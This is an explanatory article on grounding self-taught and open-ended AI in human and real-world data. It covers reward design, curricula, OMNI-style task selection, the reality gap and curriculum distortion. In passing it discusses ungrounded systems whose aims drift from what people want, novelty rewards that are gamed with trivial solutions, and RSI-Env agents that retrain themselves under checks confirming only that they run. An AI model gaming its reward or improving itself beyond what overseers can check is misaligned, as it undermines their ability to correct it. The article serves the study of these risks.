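# Grounding self-taught AI in human and real-world data

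## How AI can learn without human examples, and what grounding means

Most AI systems in wide use learned from records of what people have written, drawn, said or done. A smaller family of systems learns mainly from its own activity. Such a system acts in a game or a simulator, plays against copies of itself, or comes out of a long run of random variation and selection, and it needs few human examples or none. Grounding means tying some part of that learning process to data from people or from the real world, so that what the system learns applies there. (Philosophers use the word for a different matter, the symbol grounding problem, which is how a word or symbol comes to mean anything at all.)

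An AI system that learns by copying people tends to inherit their limits, while one that learns by experimenting may discover things nobody has thought of. Experimenting freely also carries a risk, because without outside data the system may become very good at things nobody needs, or good at useful things in ways nobody can understand.

### Records, rewards, self-play and evolution

Learning from human records is the most familiar method. A program adjusts the parameters of a neural network (a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers) until the network's output matches the records as closely as possible. A large language model, for example, learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. AlphaGo, the program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the world champion at the board game Go, also started from human records. MIT Technology Review's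 *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) describes AlphaGo as learning by studying games between human players.

Reinforcement learning can work without human examples. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, describes it as trial and error in pursuit of a reward set by the trainer, and compares it to operant conditioning, the psychologists' method of shaping behaviour through its consequences. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action, and is usually a neural network. The reward is a number that measures how well the system has done. Training usually takes place in a simulator, a program that computes the result of each action, so mistakes do little harm and the system can make millions of them. For instance, a simulated robot arm can move at random until it happens to lift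 a cup and receives a reward of 1. It then makes the movements that preceded the lift slightly more often.

Written out, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, P_w)}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_w(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The innermost term, $R_w(s_t, a_t)$, is the reward in task $w$ for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less (at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one). $P_w$ is the simulator's rule for what happens next, and $p$ is how often training presents each task. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols are averages, one over the courses of events $\tau$ that might unfold within a task and the other over tasks. Training improves only $\pi$, and much of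 the subject of grounding concerns where $p$, $P$ and $R$ come from.

In self-play, copies of the system serve as its opponents, partners or task-setters. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go from the rules alone, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate version, had already stopped training on human games. Self-play works well partly because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays only against a master loses every game and gets the same reward each time, so it cannot tell better moves from worse ones. Against an equal, it wins about half its games, and the results help it make that distinction. As the copies improve, the game gets harder without anyone having to find stronger opponents.

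Evolutionary search works on a whole population of candidates at once. To get a simulated creature to walk, a program can try a thousand random controllers, keep the hundred that travel farthest, copy those with small random changes, and repeat for a few hundred generations. Evolutionary search needs only a final score for each candidate, not a measure of how much each step contributed, so it is useful for designs that succeed or fail as a whole.

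All of these methods can serve a fixed goal, such as winning at chess. In open-ended learning, the system has no fixed final goal and keeps finding or inventing new tasks for itself. A program might draw obstacle courses for the walking creature, keep the ones the creature can almost cross, train it on them, and then draw harder ones, repeating this indefinitely. In the formula, the system now produces $p$ as well as $\pi$. Grounding matters most here, because there are unlimited possible tasks and people care about very few of them.

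### The learning loop

Each turn of the loop has five steps, and outside data can enter at every one. Suppose a company uses simulation to train a robot to fetch boxes in its warehouse.

1. A person or a program chooses a task, say fetching a box from shelf 14 with one aisle blocked. The changing selection of tasks is the curriculum. A log of orders that real customers placed can steer it.
2. A simulator produces the world: the friction of the floor, the weight of the box, the people walking about. It may consist of hand-written physics code, or it may be a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next. Measurements from a real warehouse can correct it. Whatever error remains contributes to the reality gap, which shows up as a loss of performance when the robot moves to the real floor.
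3. The policy acts in that world, and the software stores what the robot sensed, what it did and what followed. These stored runs are the training data. Engineers can mix in recordings of human workers doing the same job.
4. A scoring rule assigns the reward, perhaps 1 for a delivered box minus a little for each second. The score can also draw on ratings by staff, on a sensor that detects broken goods, or on a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether the result is right without relying on the system's own opinion.
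5. A learning algorithm changes the policy, so that actions which led to more reward than usual become more probable. Engineers can add a pull towards an anchor policy, which is a model of how people act, so that the robot (for example) passes on the side of the aisle where its human colleagues expect it.

Then the loop starts again with the changed policy. The chip maker NVIDIA, which is helping to build hardware and software for this sort of training, summarizes the cycle as "act, observe, score and update" and contrasts it with pretraining, in which a fixed set of human data flows through the system. This summary adequately describes what the chips have to do, but it leaves out choosing the task and building the world, the two steps that determine what there is to learn.

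The loop is closed if no fresh outside data enters at any step. A closed loop still depends on human decisions, since somebody wrote the simulator and picked the reward, but those decisions are not data. For example, an engineer who has guessed 0.6 for the friction of the floor can ground that number by dragging a weight across the real floor to measure its friction.

AI systems also learn different things from human data and real-world data. A thermometer reading or the yield of a chemical reaction involves no human opinion, and a system could learn a great deal of chemistry from such measurements without learning how chemists talk or what they would refuse to make. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed "grounded rewards", which are signals of this kind that come from the environment itself.

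The most famous successes of self-taught AI are in board games, which are an unusual case. The rules of Go define the game completely, so the simulator is exact and there is no reality gap. The task never changes, and the reward is the result of the game, which the rules determine. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that a system can reach superhuman skill without human examples, but almost no evidence about what happens when someone has to guess at the tasks, the world or the reward.

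### Two claims about ungrounded learning

The case for grounding rests on two claims, and people often run them together.

One problem is that ungrounded learning drifts away from useful tasks. Training maximises $J$ under the simulation's $p$, $P$ and $R$, but users need a high $J$ under the tasks, physics and values of the place where the system will work. The best policy for the simulation may be a poor one there. A mismatch in $p$ alone can cause this. Suppose the curriculum blocks an aisle in half of all training runs, because blocked aisles are hard and make for good practice, while in the real warehouse this happens one time in a hundred. A cautious policy delivers 90% of boxes when an aisle is blocked and 80% when all are clear, while a brisk policy delivers 50% and 98%. The cautious policy wins in training, by 85% to 74%, but loses in the warehouse, by about 80% to 97.5%. Even if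 the simulator's physics were perfect and the reward exactly right, the company would end up with the wrong policy, because the training ignored the ground-truth distribution, which is how often each situation occurs where the system will be used.

The other claim is that ungrounded learning yields minds that people cannot read or align. Reading is a matter of interpretability: can people work out what the system has learned and why it acts as it does? Alignment is the degree to which its aims and conduct fit what people want and need from it. The reasoning behind this claim is mostly about side effects. A model that learns from human text picks up human words, categories and habits along the way, including ones that no one set out to teach. A reward for delivered boxes pays for delivered boxes and nothing else. Very many policies may earn about the same reward, and nothing in the training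 favours the ones that a person could follow or would approve of. (The comparison is one of degree. A network that learned from human text is hard to read too, and copying people is no guarantee of good conduct.)

Either claim can hold without the other, as two versions of the warehouse robot show. In the first, an unconstrained curriculum leads the robot to stack boxes into ever taller towers, which nobody wants, but its policy happens to be a list of twenty if-then rules that any supervisor can read. In the second, the company trains the robot on its real order log and careful measurements of its own floor, and the policy is a network with fifty million parameters. Delivery times halve, but nobody can say why the robot waits in aisle 6 around noon, or whether it would still keep clear of people on a day when passing close to them saved time. The order log kept this second robot on useful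 work but didn't make its policy readable.

So evidence for one claim does not support the other, and a remedy for one problem does not fix the other. Testing usefulness requires a trial on real tasks. Testing readability requires people to try to explain or predict what the system does. Because a policy can be fully readable and still bad, alignment needs a separate test, preferably in situations where the reward conflicts with what people want.

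### Ineffable Intelligence

The question has become practical in 2026 largely because of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is pursuing superintelligence (AI that goes well beyond human ability) by reinforcement learning. Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded it. Fortune (2026) reported from the British company register that the company was formed in November 2025 and that Silver became a director on 16 January 2026. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn reports that the venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and calls it the largest seed investment (a start-up's first major round of funding) ever made in Europe.

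The British state also invested, through its Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* keeps the sums confidential but gives the fund's typical investment as £1–10 million. If this investment was typical, the fund supplied about one per cent of the round, and its backing matters more as an endorsement. When the company chose Google Cloud as its preferred computing supplier in June, Stanciuc observed that the company still had no product.

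Ineffable's description of itself in the announcement from Google Cloud (2026) is a very clear statement of ungrounded, open-ended learning. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that will "endlessly discover knowledge and skills, without relying on human data", starting from elementary motor skills. It expects the system to rediscover and then surpass humanity's greatest inventions, including language, science, mathematics and technology. NVIDIA quotes Silver as arguing that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans already know, and that discovering new knowledge takes systems that learn from experience.

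The announcement does not specify who or what will choose the superlearner's tasks, or where its rewards will come from. Those details matter a lot because "without human data" need not mean without real-world data. Rewards from laboratory instruments would ground a superlearner in the world, which would greatly weaken the claim about useless skills but leave the claim about unreadable minds mostly intact. NVIDIA expects the training to use forms of experience "quite distinct from human language", possibly with new kinds of network and new training algorithms. Even if a system rediscovered language for itself, there is no obvious reason that language would resemble English or any other human language.

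Kahn reported in September that six "cofounders" had joined Ineffable. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy video game StarCraft II. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, also worked on teams of agents that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, and now oversees Ineffable's science team. Another, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning, and was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes his appointment as a sign that the company will automate some of that research. If it does, people would no longer fully design the rule that changes the policy in the fifth step of the loop.

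It is unknown whether any of this carries over from games to science. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* calls the plan a high-stakes scientific bet because trial and error has succeeded in closed systems such as Go and StarCraft but remains unproven on anything as broad as human knowledge. It adds that a superlearner may be less immediately useful and less predictable than current AI, and that safety will be a big hurdle for a system that learns independently of human input. These are a trade publication's judgements, not experimental findings, but they are close to the two claims above. The Google Cloud and NVIDIA announcements set out no position on safety, but this is weak evidence about the company's thinking, since announcements about computing infrastructure are unlikely to include one.

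## Choosing which tasks are worth learning

An open-ended system sets its own mix of tasks ($p$ in the training objective), so it needs a way to choose tasks worth learning.

### Learning potential, diversity and grounding

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argued explicitly for grounding this choice. They said that AI research had become good at fitting models to data but had neglected which data to fit. A fixed dataset goes out of date, and an agent eventually learns all it can from a fixed simulator. Their running example was a virtual assistant that chats with its user and carries out jobs on websites. To keep such an assistant improving, they proposed searching over all possible tasks, each a computer program that defines a world, the available actions and the reward.

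A search for tasks needs a score, and the natural one is learning potential, $C(m, \pi)$, which is how much the current policy $\pi$ stands to gain from practising task $m$. It is high only if the system does the task imperfectly, practice improves it reasonably fast, and the right behaviour doesn't conflict with what the system learns from other tasks. Nobody can measure learning potential directly, so researchers use substitutes such as regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the system gets. A good substitute has to discount pure chance. Otherwise, guessing coin flips would always seem worth practising, because the system never stops making mistakes.

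Jiang and colleagues expected this score to fail on its own. Most candidate programs do not run, so the search might go through an astronomical number of them before finding one that does. Most of those that run are nonsense. And once the search has found a fertile patch, it may stay there and turn out variations for ever. They therefore added two terms:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m}\left[\,C(m,\pi) \;+\; \alpha_D \sum_{m_i \in \hat{M}} \Delta_D(m, m_i) \;-\; \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, \Delta_G(m, m_k)\right]$$

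The middle term rewards diversity by adding up the distances $\Delta_D$ between the candidate and the tasks in $\hat{M}$, a limited list of the best ones found so far. The last term grounds the search by subtracting the distance $\Delta_G$ between the candidate and each seed task $m_k$, which is a task people chose because they care about it. All the weights are positive. Each seed has its own weight $\alpha_k$, so people can steer the search by adding a seed or raising the weight of an existing one. The two distances can be of different kinds. For example, one might count the edits needed to turn one program into another, while the other might check whether a simulated object obeys the laws of physics.

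This example uses invented numbers for the virtual assistant to show how the terms interact. In it, $\alpha_D$ is fixed at 0.5 and all the seeds share one grounding weight, $\alpha_G$.

| Task | Learning potential | Diversity | Distance from seeds | Score, $\alpha_G=0$ | Score, $\alpha_G=1$ | Score, $\alpha_G=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a train | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | **0.6** | −0.3 |
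| One more variant of an endless maze | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | **1.0** | 0.1 | −8.0 |
| Copy of a seed task | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** |

Without grounding, the assistant practises mazes. With a weight of 10, it repeats a task from which it has almost nothing left to learn, because every other candidate is penalised too heavily for being different. Booking a train scores highest for any weight between 0.375 and 6. That range is wide, but it depends on the scales of the three quantities, which change during training. Once the assistant can book trains, for example, the learning potential of that task falls towards zero. Jiang and colleagues list both the strength of grounding and how the weights should change over time as open questions. Their position paper contains no experiment that uses the full criterion.

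### Stepping stones

The main argument against setting the grounding weight high, and accepting some dull repetition for the sake of safety, comes from novelty search, a form of evolutionary search that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011. Novelty search ignores the goal and keeps whichever candidates behave differently from all earlier ones. For example, suppose a robot starts in a maze next to a wall, with the exit just behind it. A program that keeps the robots that end up closest to the exit will breed robots that press against the wall. If the program instead keeps the robots that reach new places, some of their descendants will go the long way round and get out.

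Jiang and colleagues treat it as well known in evolutionary computing that novelty search can find simpler and more effective solutions than a direct search for the objective. It does so through stepping stones, intermediate results that are useful later but don't resemble the goal and that a direct search therefore throws away. (Stanley and Lehman drew the same lesson from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked.)

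POET, a system that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses stepping stones to train agents. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how POET trains a population of agents, each paired with its own obstacle course. The program makes small random changes to the courses, looks for new ones that are challenging and that distinguish the agents from one another, and occasionally moves an agent to another agent's course. Because of these moves, agents learn to solve courses that they fail to solve when trained on them directly, and nobody has to know in advance which easy course prepares an agent for which hard one.

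The grounding term penalises this sort of detour. Suppose a puzzle about fitting coloured blocks into time slots would teach the virtual assistant the scheduling it later needs for journeys with several changes. If the puzzle gets 0.6 for each of learning potential, diversity and distance, its score is $0.9 - 0.6\,\alpha_G$, which beats both the maze and the train only if $\alpha_G$ is between about 0.33 and 0.4. The range is narrow because $C$ measures what the assistant gains from the puzzle now, and no term measures what the puzzle makes learnable later. The diversity bonus helps stepping stones like this somewhat, but it helps every other unusual task equally.

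POET didn't need a grounding term because its designers had restricted it to courses for a walking agent, so even its strangest environments were relevant to walking. The same restriction limits POET, which Hughes and colleagues expect to stop producing anything new once its agents can solve every terrain its settings can express. Allowing a wider range of tasks delays that point but also allows pointless tasks again. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) borrows the phrase "tension between control and creativity" for this trade-off and suspects that it is fundamental to all open-ended systems.

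### Language models in place of seed tasks

Seed tasks are also awkward in practice because someone has to write them, along with a distance function that separates the differences that matter from the ones that don't. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed getting both from a language model. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained to predict their text should have learned the distinction. Lehman and Stanley, who invented novelty search, both worked on this way of limiting novelty.

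Zhang and colleagues observe that filtering for learning potential still leaves far too many tasks. A household robot could spend for ever learning to arrange the cutlery in slightly new ways. They are also sceptical of any hand-written formula for how interesting a task is, because of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). For instance, a system rewarded for novelty can produce any number of trivial solutions that differ only on the surface.

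OMNI chooses tasks as follows:

1. The software tests the agent at intervals and compares a fast-moving average of its success rate on each task with a slow-moving one. The gap is the learning progress. It counts in both directions, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.
2. Each task gets a sampling weight that rises with its learning progress.
3. A language model receives a description of the environment, a list of what the agent already does well and some examples of good choices, and labels the remaining tasks as interesting or boring.
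4. The software multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001.

Jiang and colleagues add their terms, whereas OMNI multiplies its terms. A task the agent has mastered shows no learning progress, so OMNI gives it almost no weight, however interesting it is. This prevents one of the failures in the table above, getting stuck on copies of a seed task. OMNI can still discard a stepping stone if the language model labels it boring.

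The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers took 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones ("collect 7 wood") and 1,023 that the software always scored as failures. If an agent chose tasks by learning progress alone and progressed equally on all 105 achievable tasks, 86% of its practice would go to the boring ones. With a perfect judge of which tasks were interesting, that share would be 0.6%. The researchers also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of written instruction, and AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of tasks. Each figure below is the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

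| Test | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all 105 achievable tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The second row is the most surprising. OMNI agents hardly practised the boring tasks, yet they learned roughly 68 of them, while agents that practised them a lot learned about 46. Apparently an agent that has the basic skill can learn the variations with little extra practice, at least where collecting seven pieces of wood just means collecting wood seven times. This is some evidence against the worry that a preference for interesting tasks leaves a system bad at routine ones. But a task in Crafter counted as learned at a success rate of 20%, and routine jobs in a warehouse have to succeed nearly every time.

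Both results have weaknesses as evidence about human interest. In Crafter, the researchers decided which tasks were interesting and designed most of the others to be boring. GPT-3, the language model in that test, mainly had to recognize that "collect 7 wood" repeats "collect wood". It did this almost as well as an oracle, and it also handled boring tasks that were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones. In the kitchen test, GPT-4 generated the tasks, and its prompt asked for ones that were learnable as well as interesting, so it suggested tasks like picking up a knife. The two baselines drew random sequences of up to ten steps, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and then slicing the bread. Some of the gap between 13 and 2 must come from this difference in difficulty.

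OMNI's tasks in Crafter and BabyAI came from a fixed list. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models write each task from scratch as code for a physics simulator. One model reads some earlier successes and failures and describes a new task in words. A second turns the description into a program with its own world and reward, and tries again, up to five times, if the program doesn't compile. A third compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting. A simulated wheeled robot then trains on the task by reinforcement learning. Separate generated code checks whether the robot succeeded, and the result goes into the archive, which the first model uses to describe the next task.

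In the run the paper shows in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the software discarded one as uninteresting. The system drew on its archive of earlier tasks to propose new ones. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. When it failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. In a longer run of 200 rounds without training, the tasks spread from three seed descriptions with no moving objects to moving platforms, levers and ball games. The system did not penalise tasks for being far from the seeds, so only the language models' judgements of which tasks were sensible kept the search from drifting.

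To isolate the effect of that sense, Faldor and colleagues removed every request for interesting tasks from the prompts and dropped the final check. The tasks became less diverse. To measure diversity, they placed each task on a map according to its text and code, then counted the squares that the tasks covered. The direction of the result is plausible, but the test was small. With only three runs per method, the exact form of their significance test cannot give the p-value below 0.05 that they report, so they must have used an approximation or several data points per run.

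Their measure of progress has a more serious problem. An older measure counts the new environments that are neither too easy nor too hard and that the system eventually solves. Jiang points out that a system could raise this count forever by learning to solve one maze after another. Faldor and colleagues therefore count only tasks that a language model also judges interesting. OMNI-EPIC scores higher on this measure than the system it was compared with, but the comparison is close to circular, because only OMNI-EPIC used a language model's judgement of interest to select its tasks. Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people whether the robot had completed its task, and their answers matched the software's 72.7% of the time, but they didn't ask whether the tasks were worth doing.

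### Open-endedness for an observer

A maze generator that counts as endlessly inventive for one measure and as stuck for another suggests that open-endedness depends on who is looking. Hughes and colleagues build this into their definition. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artefacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which might be designs, theorems or policies. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts a later one, $X_T$, and makes an error $\ell(t, T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

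$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In an open-ended system, there is always a later output that is harder to predict, and seeing more of the past always helps an observer predict what comes next. A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns all there is to know about static. A television that someone keeps switching to random, unrelated channels fails the second, because the old channels give no clue to the next. The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A stream of new aircraft designs is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could learn nothing from it, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace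 might find nothing new in it.

The definition contains no term for interest. Hughes and colleagues instead represent interest through the observer's choice of loss $\ell$, which determines which errors count. That choice can decide whether a system is open-ended. Suppose a program draws ever larger mazes in a fixed style, and maze $T$ has $N_T$ cells. After $t$ mazes the observer's error per cell is $h + c/t$, where $h$ is due to pure chance and $c/t$ shrinks as the style becomes familiar. If the loss adds up the errors over all cells, then $\ell(t,T) = N_T\,(h + c/t)$. This grows with the size of the maze and falls with experience, so the program satisfies both conditions and is open-ended. If the loss is the average error per cell, it equals $h + c/t$ for every later maze, so the same program fails the novelty condition. The definition therefore doesn't settle which tasks are worth learning,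 but anyone who applies it must state whose judgement they are using and what that judgement counts.

Hughes and colleagues give humans first place among observers in AI research, because the aim is to produce things of value to people and society. They note that this also grounds the system and makes the search much smaller. But human memory is limited, and someone who reads ever harder encyclopaedia articles will eventually forget the early ones that the later ones rely on. From then on, a longer history no longer helps, and the articles stop being learnable for that reader. An AI observer with a better memory could still find the same system open-ended. By this definition, then, a system that goes beyond what humans can understand is no longer open-ended for them, even if it keeps making discoveries. The two claims about ungrounded learning, which are separate in general, both apply here.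 If people cannot learn from what a system produces, its results are unreadable and also fail the test of open-endedness that was supposed to make them valuable.

Discoveries that people can understand are still not guaranteed to be useful. AlphaGo counts as open-ended because it kept finding policies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, but all of its discoveries are about Go. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins could spend its time on obscure theorems and useless proteins. They suggest adding a proxy observer to the system to guide it towards what the real observer would value, and they cite OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as early evidence that a language model can do this. Such a system is open-ended for the language model, and for people only to the extent that the model's judgement of what is interesting matches theirs.

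### Whose notion of interesting

That judgement has at least two human sources, the people whose writing the model learned from and the person who writes the prompt. In OMNI, the prompt included the researchers' own examples of interesting choices. *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, shows the second source clearly. Google's Gemini model sets the tasks while the agent plays, and a reward model based on Gemini scores the results. Whoever writes the task setter's prompt can change it to shift the distribution of tasks, $p$ in the training objective, and therefore the data the agent learns from.

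Other designs give this control to the agent. *RSI-Env* (2026) is a test environment for agents that improve themselves by retraining their own model or rewriting the software around it. Its most general prompt tells the agent to choose what to improve, avoid losing existing abilities and show evidence of progress. The checks on each new version confirm only that it loads and runs. With a prompt like that, the agent's choice depends largely on what the model learned from its training text.

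Text is a skewed guide to what people need. People write about what strikes them, and very few write about fetching the four-hundredth box of the day. A language model may recognise box-fetching as a sensible task and still have no idea how often each kind of order arrives, which is the ground-truth distribution that the warehouse robot needed. For this, the system needs records from the place where it will work. (SPICE, a method for training language models, goes some way towards this by having the model draw its tasks from a collection of real documents.)

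Researchers can check a language model's taste in mathematics against people's, because mathematicians leave records of what they value. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. People have singled out some of these theorems: contributors marked them as main results, curators put them on lists such as "100 theorems", or they were given a name. Gangloff had a language model rate how significant working mathematicians would find each theorem, and compared its ratings with those of a simple statistical model that used only measurable features, such as the length of the statement and the depth of the chain of results below it. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a theorem people singled out above one they did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

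| Method | Marked as a main result | On a curated list | Has a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, statement only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Measurable features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The language model is far better than guessing, which supports the basic idea behind OMNI. When it could also read the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. This is a fairly specific notion of interest, closer to a textbook committee's than to that of a researcher following a hunch, and it should help least where no canon exists yet. Simple recall does not explain the ratings, though, since the model did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones.

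Gangloff also found that mathematicians largely agree on what is interesting. A single set of weights on the features kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three kinds of selection. Mathematicians in fields such as algebra and probability showed no tastes distinct to their field, though individual authors had small but stable tastes of their own. Gangloff acknowledges that this agreement may just reflect a shared education. It also doesn't show whether a nurse and a warehouse manager would want a robot to practise the same things. Gangloff notes that earlier exploring systems either defined interest relative to the system itself or took it from a language model, in both cases without comparing it with what people select.

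Two of the results bear directly on the choice of tasks. The first concerns close variants, the theorem's equivalent of rearranged cutlery. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of real theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and then tested whether the judge could pick out the original. It ranked the original first in 45% of the groups, where chance would give 26%. That is a much weaker performance than OMNI's near-tie with the oracle, probably because these variants were subtler than a change of number. (The judge was an open model from 2024, well behind the best models of 2026, so the figure may understate what is now possible.)

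The second concerns definitions, which mathematicians introduce so that they can state and prove later results. Here the language model scored 0.55, barely above guessing, and the measurable features reached only 0.61. The best predictor, at 0.68, was how much later work had used the definition, so the value of a definition seems to become clear only through its later use. For theorems, by contrast, later use added nothing to what was visible at the start.

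A system that has to choose its next task cannot wait for that information. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) similarly criticizes measures of interest in general, because they often explain what a system learned after the fact, whereas the system needs a prediction before it uses the computing power. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

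## Making the simulated world match the real one

Once a system has a task, it needs a simulated world ($P_w$ in the training objective) to practise in. If the simulator's rules are wrong, the system learns to act well in the simulator but not necessarily in the real world.

### The reality gap

Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, trace much of the reality gap to simplification. Simulators often leave out seemingly minor factors such as friction, air resistance, changes in lighting and sensor delay. Simulated data also tends to be too clean. Engineers can add artificial noise, but it rarely captures the full complexity of a real workplace.

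For a policy $\pi$, the gap is the reward it earns in the simulator minus the reward it earns in the real world:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The gap therefore depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Suppose a simulator overstates how well tyres grip the floor. A warehouse robot that moves slowly will behave almost the same on the real floor, but one that takes corners at the limit of its simulated grip will slide into the shelves. Training tends to produce the second kind of robot, because speed earns reward and cornering that fast doesn't cause a slide in the simulator.

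### Tuning and randomising the simulator

The older of the two standard remedies is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the measurements. Engineers call this system identification. If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings, $y_i$ for a real measurement and $\hat{y}_i(\xi)$ for the simulator's prediction of it, they look for

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_i \left\lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i(\xi) \right\rVert^2$$

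The engineer guessed 0.6 for the warehouse floor's coefficient of friction, $\mu$. A box sliding at speed $v$ stops after $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so with that guess, a box moving at 2 metres per second should slide 0.34 metres. If the real box slides 0.41 metres, the best fit for $\mu$ is 0.5.

A simulator can fit the measurements well and still be wrong. If the speed sensor reads 10% too high, the same slide gives a friction of about 0.6, so the original guess looks correct. The measurements also cover only the conditions that someone tried, perhaps a dry floor and light boxes. And tuning can't add a part that the simulator lacks. If the simulated robot's wheels can't wobble, no friction setting will reproduce the effects of a wobbly wheel, though one may compensate for them on the test data.

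In domain randomisation, the other remedy, engineers train the policy on many versions of the simulator instead of trying to find the correct settings for one. They hope the real world will behave like one more version. They can vary what the system sees (lighting, textures, backgrounds) or how things move (masses, joint friction, contact forces). Liu and David describe a success with each. Tremblay and colleagues trained object detectors on synthetic images with random lighting, textures and poses, and got better results than with real images alone. OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation while varying the size, mass and friction of the objects it handled, and the skill carried over to the physical hand.

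Varying the simulated conditions during training often makes a robot more cautious. If friction ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 in training, a robot that can't tell how slippery the floor is has to allow 0.68 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, when 0.41 would do on the real floor. A policy with a memory can reduce some of this excess by adjusting the braking based on how far the robot slid last time. Liu and David describe such policies that adapt to new real-world handling tasks after a few trials.

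Jiang makes two further objections to randomising everything. First, someone has to choose how often each setting occurs, and the choice is arbitrary. Second, useful combinations become rarer as the number of settings grows. If a lesson depends on ten independent switches being in the right position, one random world in 1,024 will have that combination. With twenty switches, it is about one in a million. This is the main reason for using a curriculum, which selects useful worlds instead of leaving them to chance.

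### How a curriculum distorts the odds

Even in a perfect simulator, a curriculum can produce the wrong policy, as it did with the blocked aisles in the warehouse. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the cause curriculum-induced covariate shift. The curriculum changes how often something occurs in training, which does harm when the agent can't find out whether it is present before having to act. In their main example, a curriculum might often put black ice on the road. A self-driving car can't see the ice, so it may learn to drive slowly in all weather.

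The effect is easiest to see in a task with a single hidden fact. An agent walks through a series of rooms and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one of them is the right fruit, and nothing in the rooms indicates which. The right apple pays 3, the right banana pays 10, and the wrong fruit pays nothing. If the apple is right with probability $q$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{always apple: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{always banana: } 10(1-q)$$

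The apple is the better choice only if $q$ is above $10/13$, or about 77%. In the real distribution the apple is right 70% of the time, so the agent should eat the banana, which earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. If the curriculum makes the apple right 90% of the time, the apple earns an average of 2.7 in training and the banana 1.0, so the agent learns to eat apples. In real use it will then average 2.1, 30% less than it would earn by eating bananas.

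The general condition comes from writing out the value of a policy after a history $\tau$, which is everything the agent has seen and done so far:

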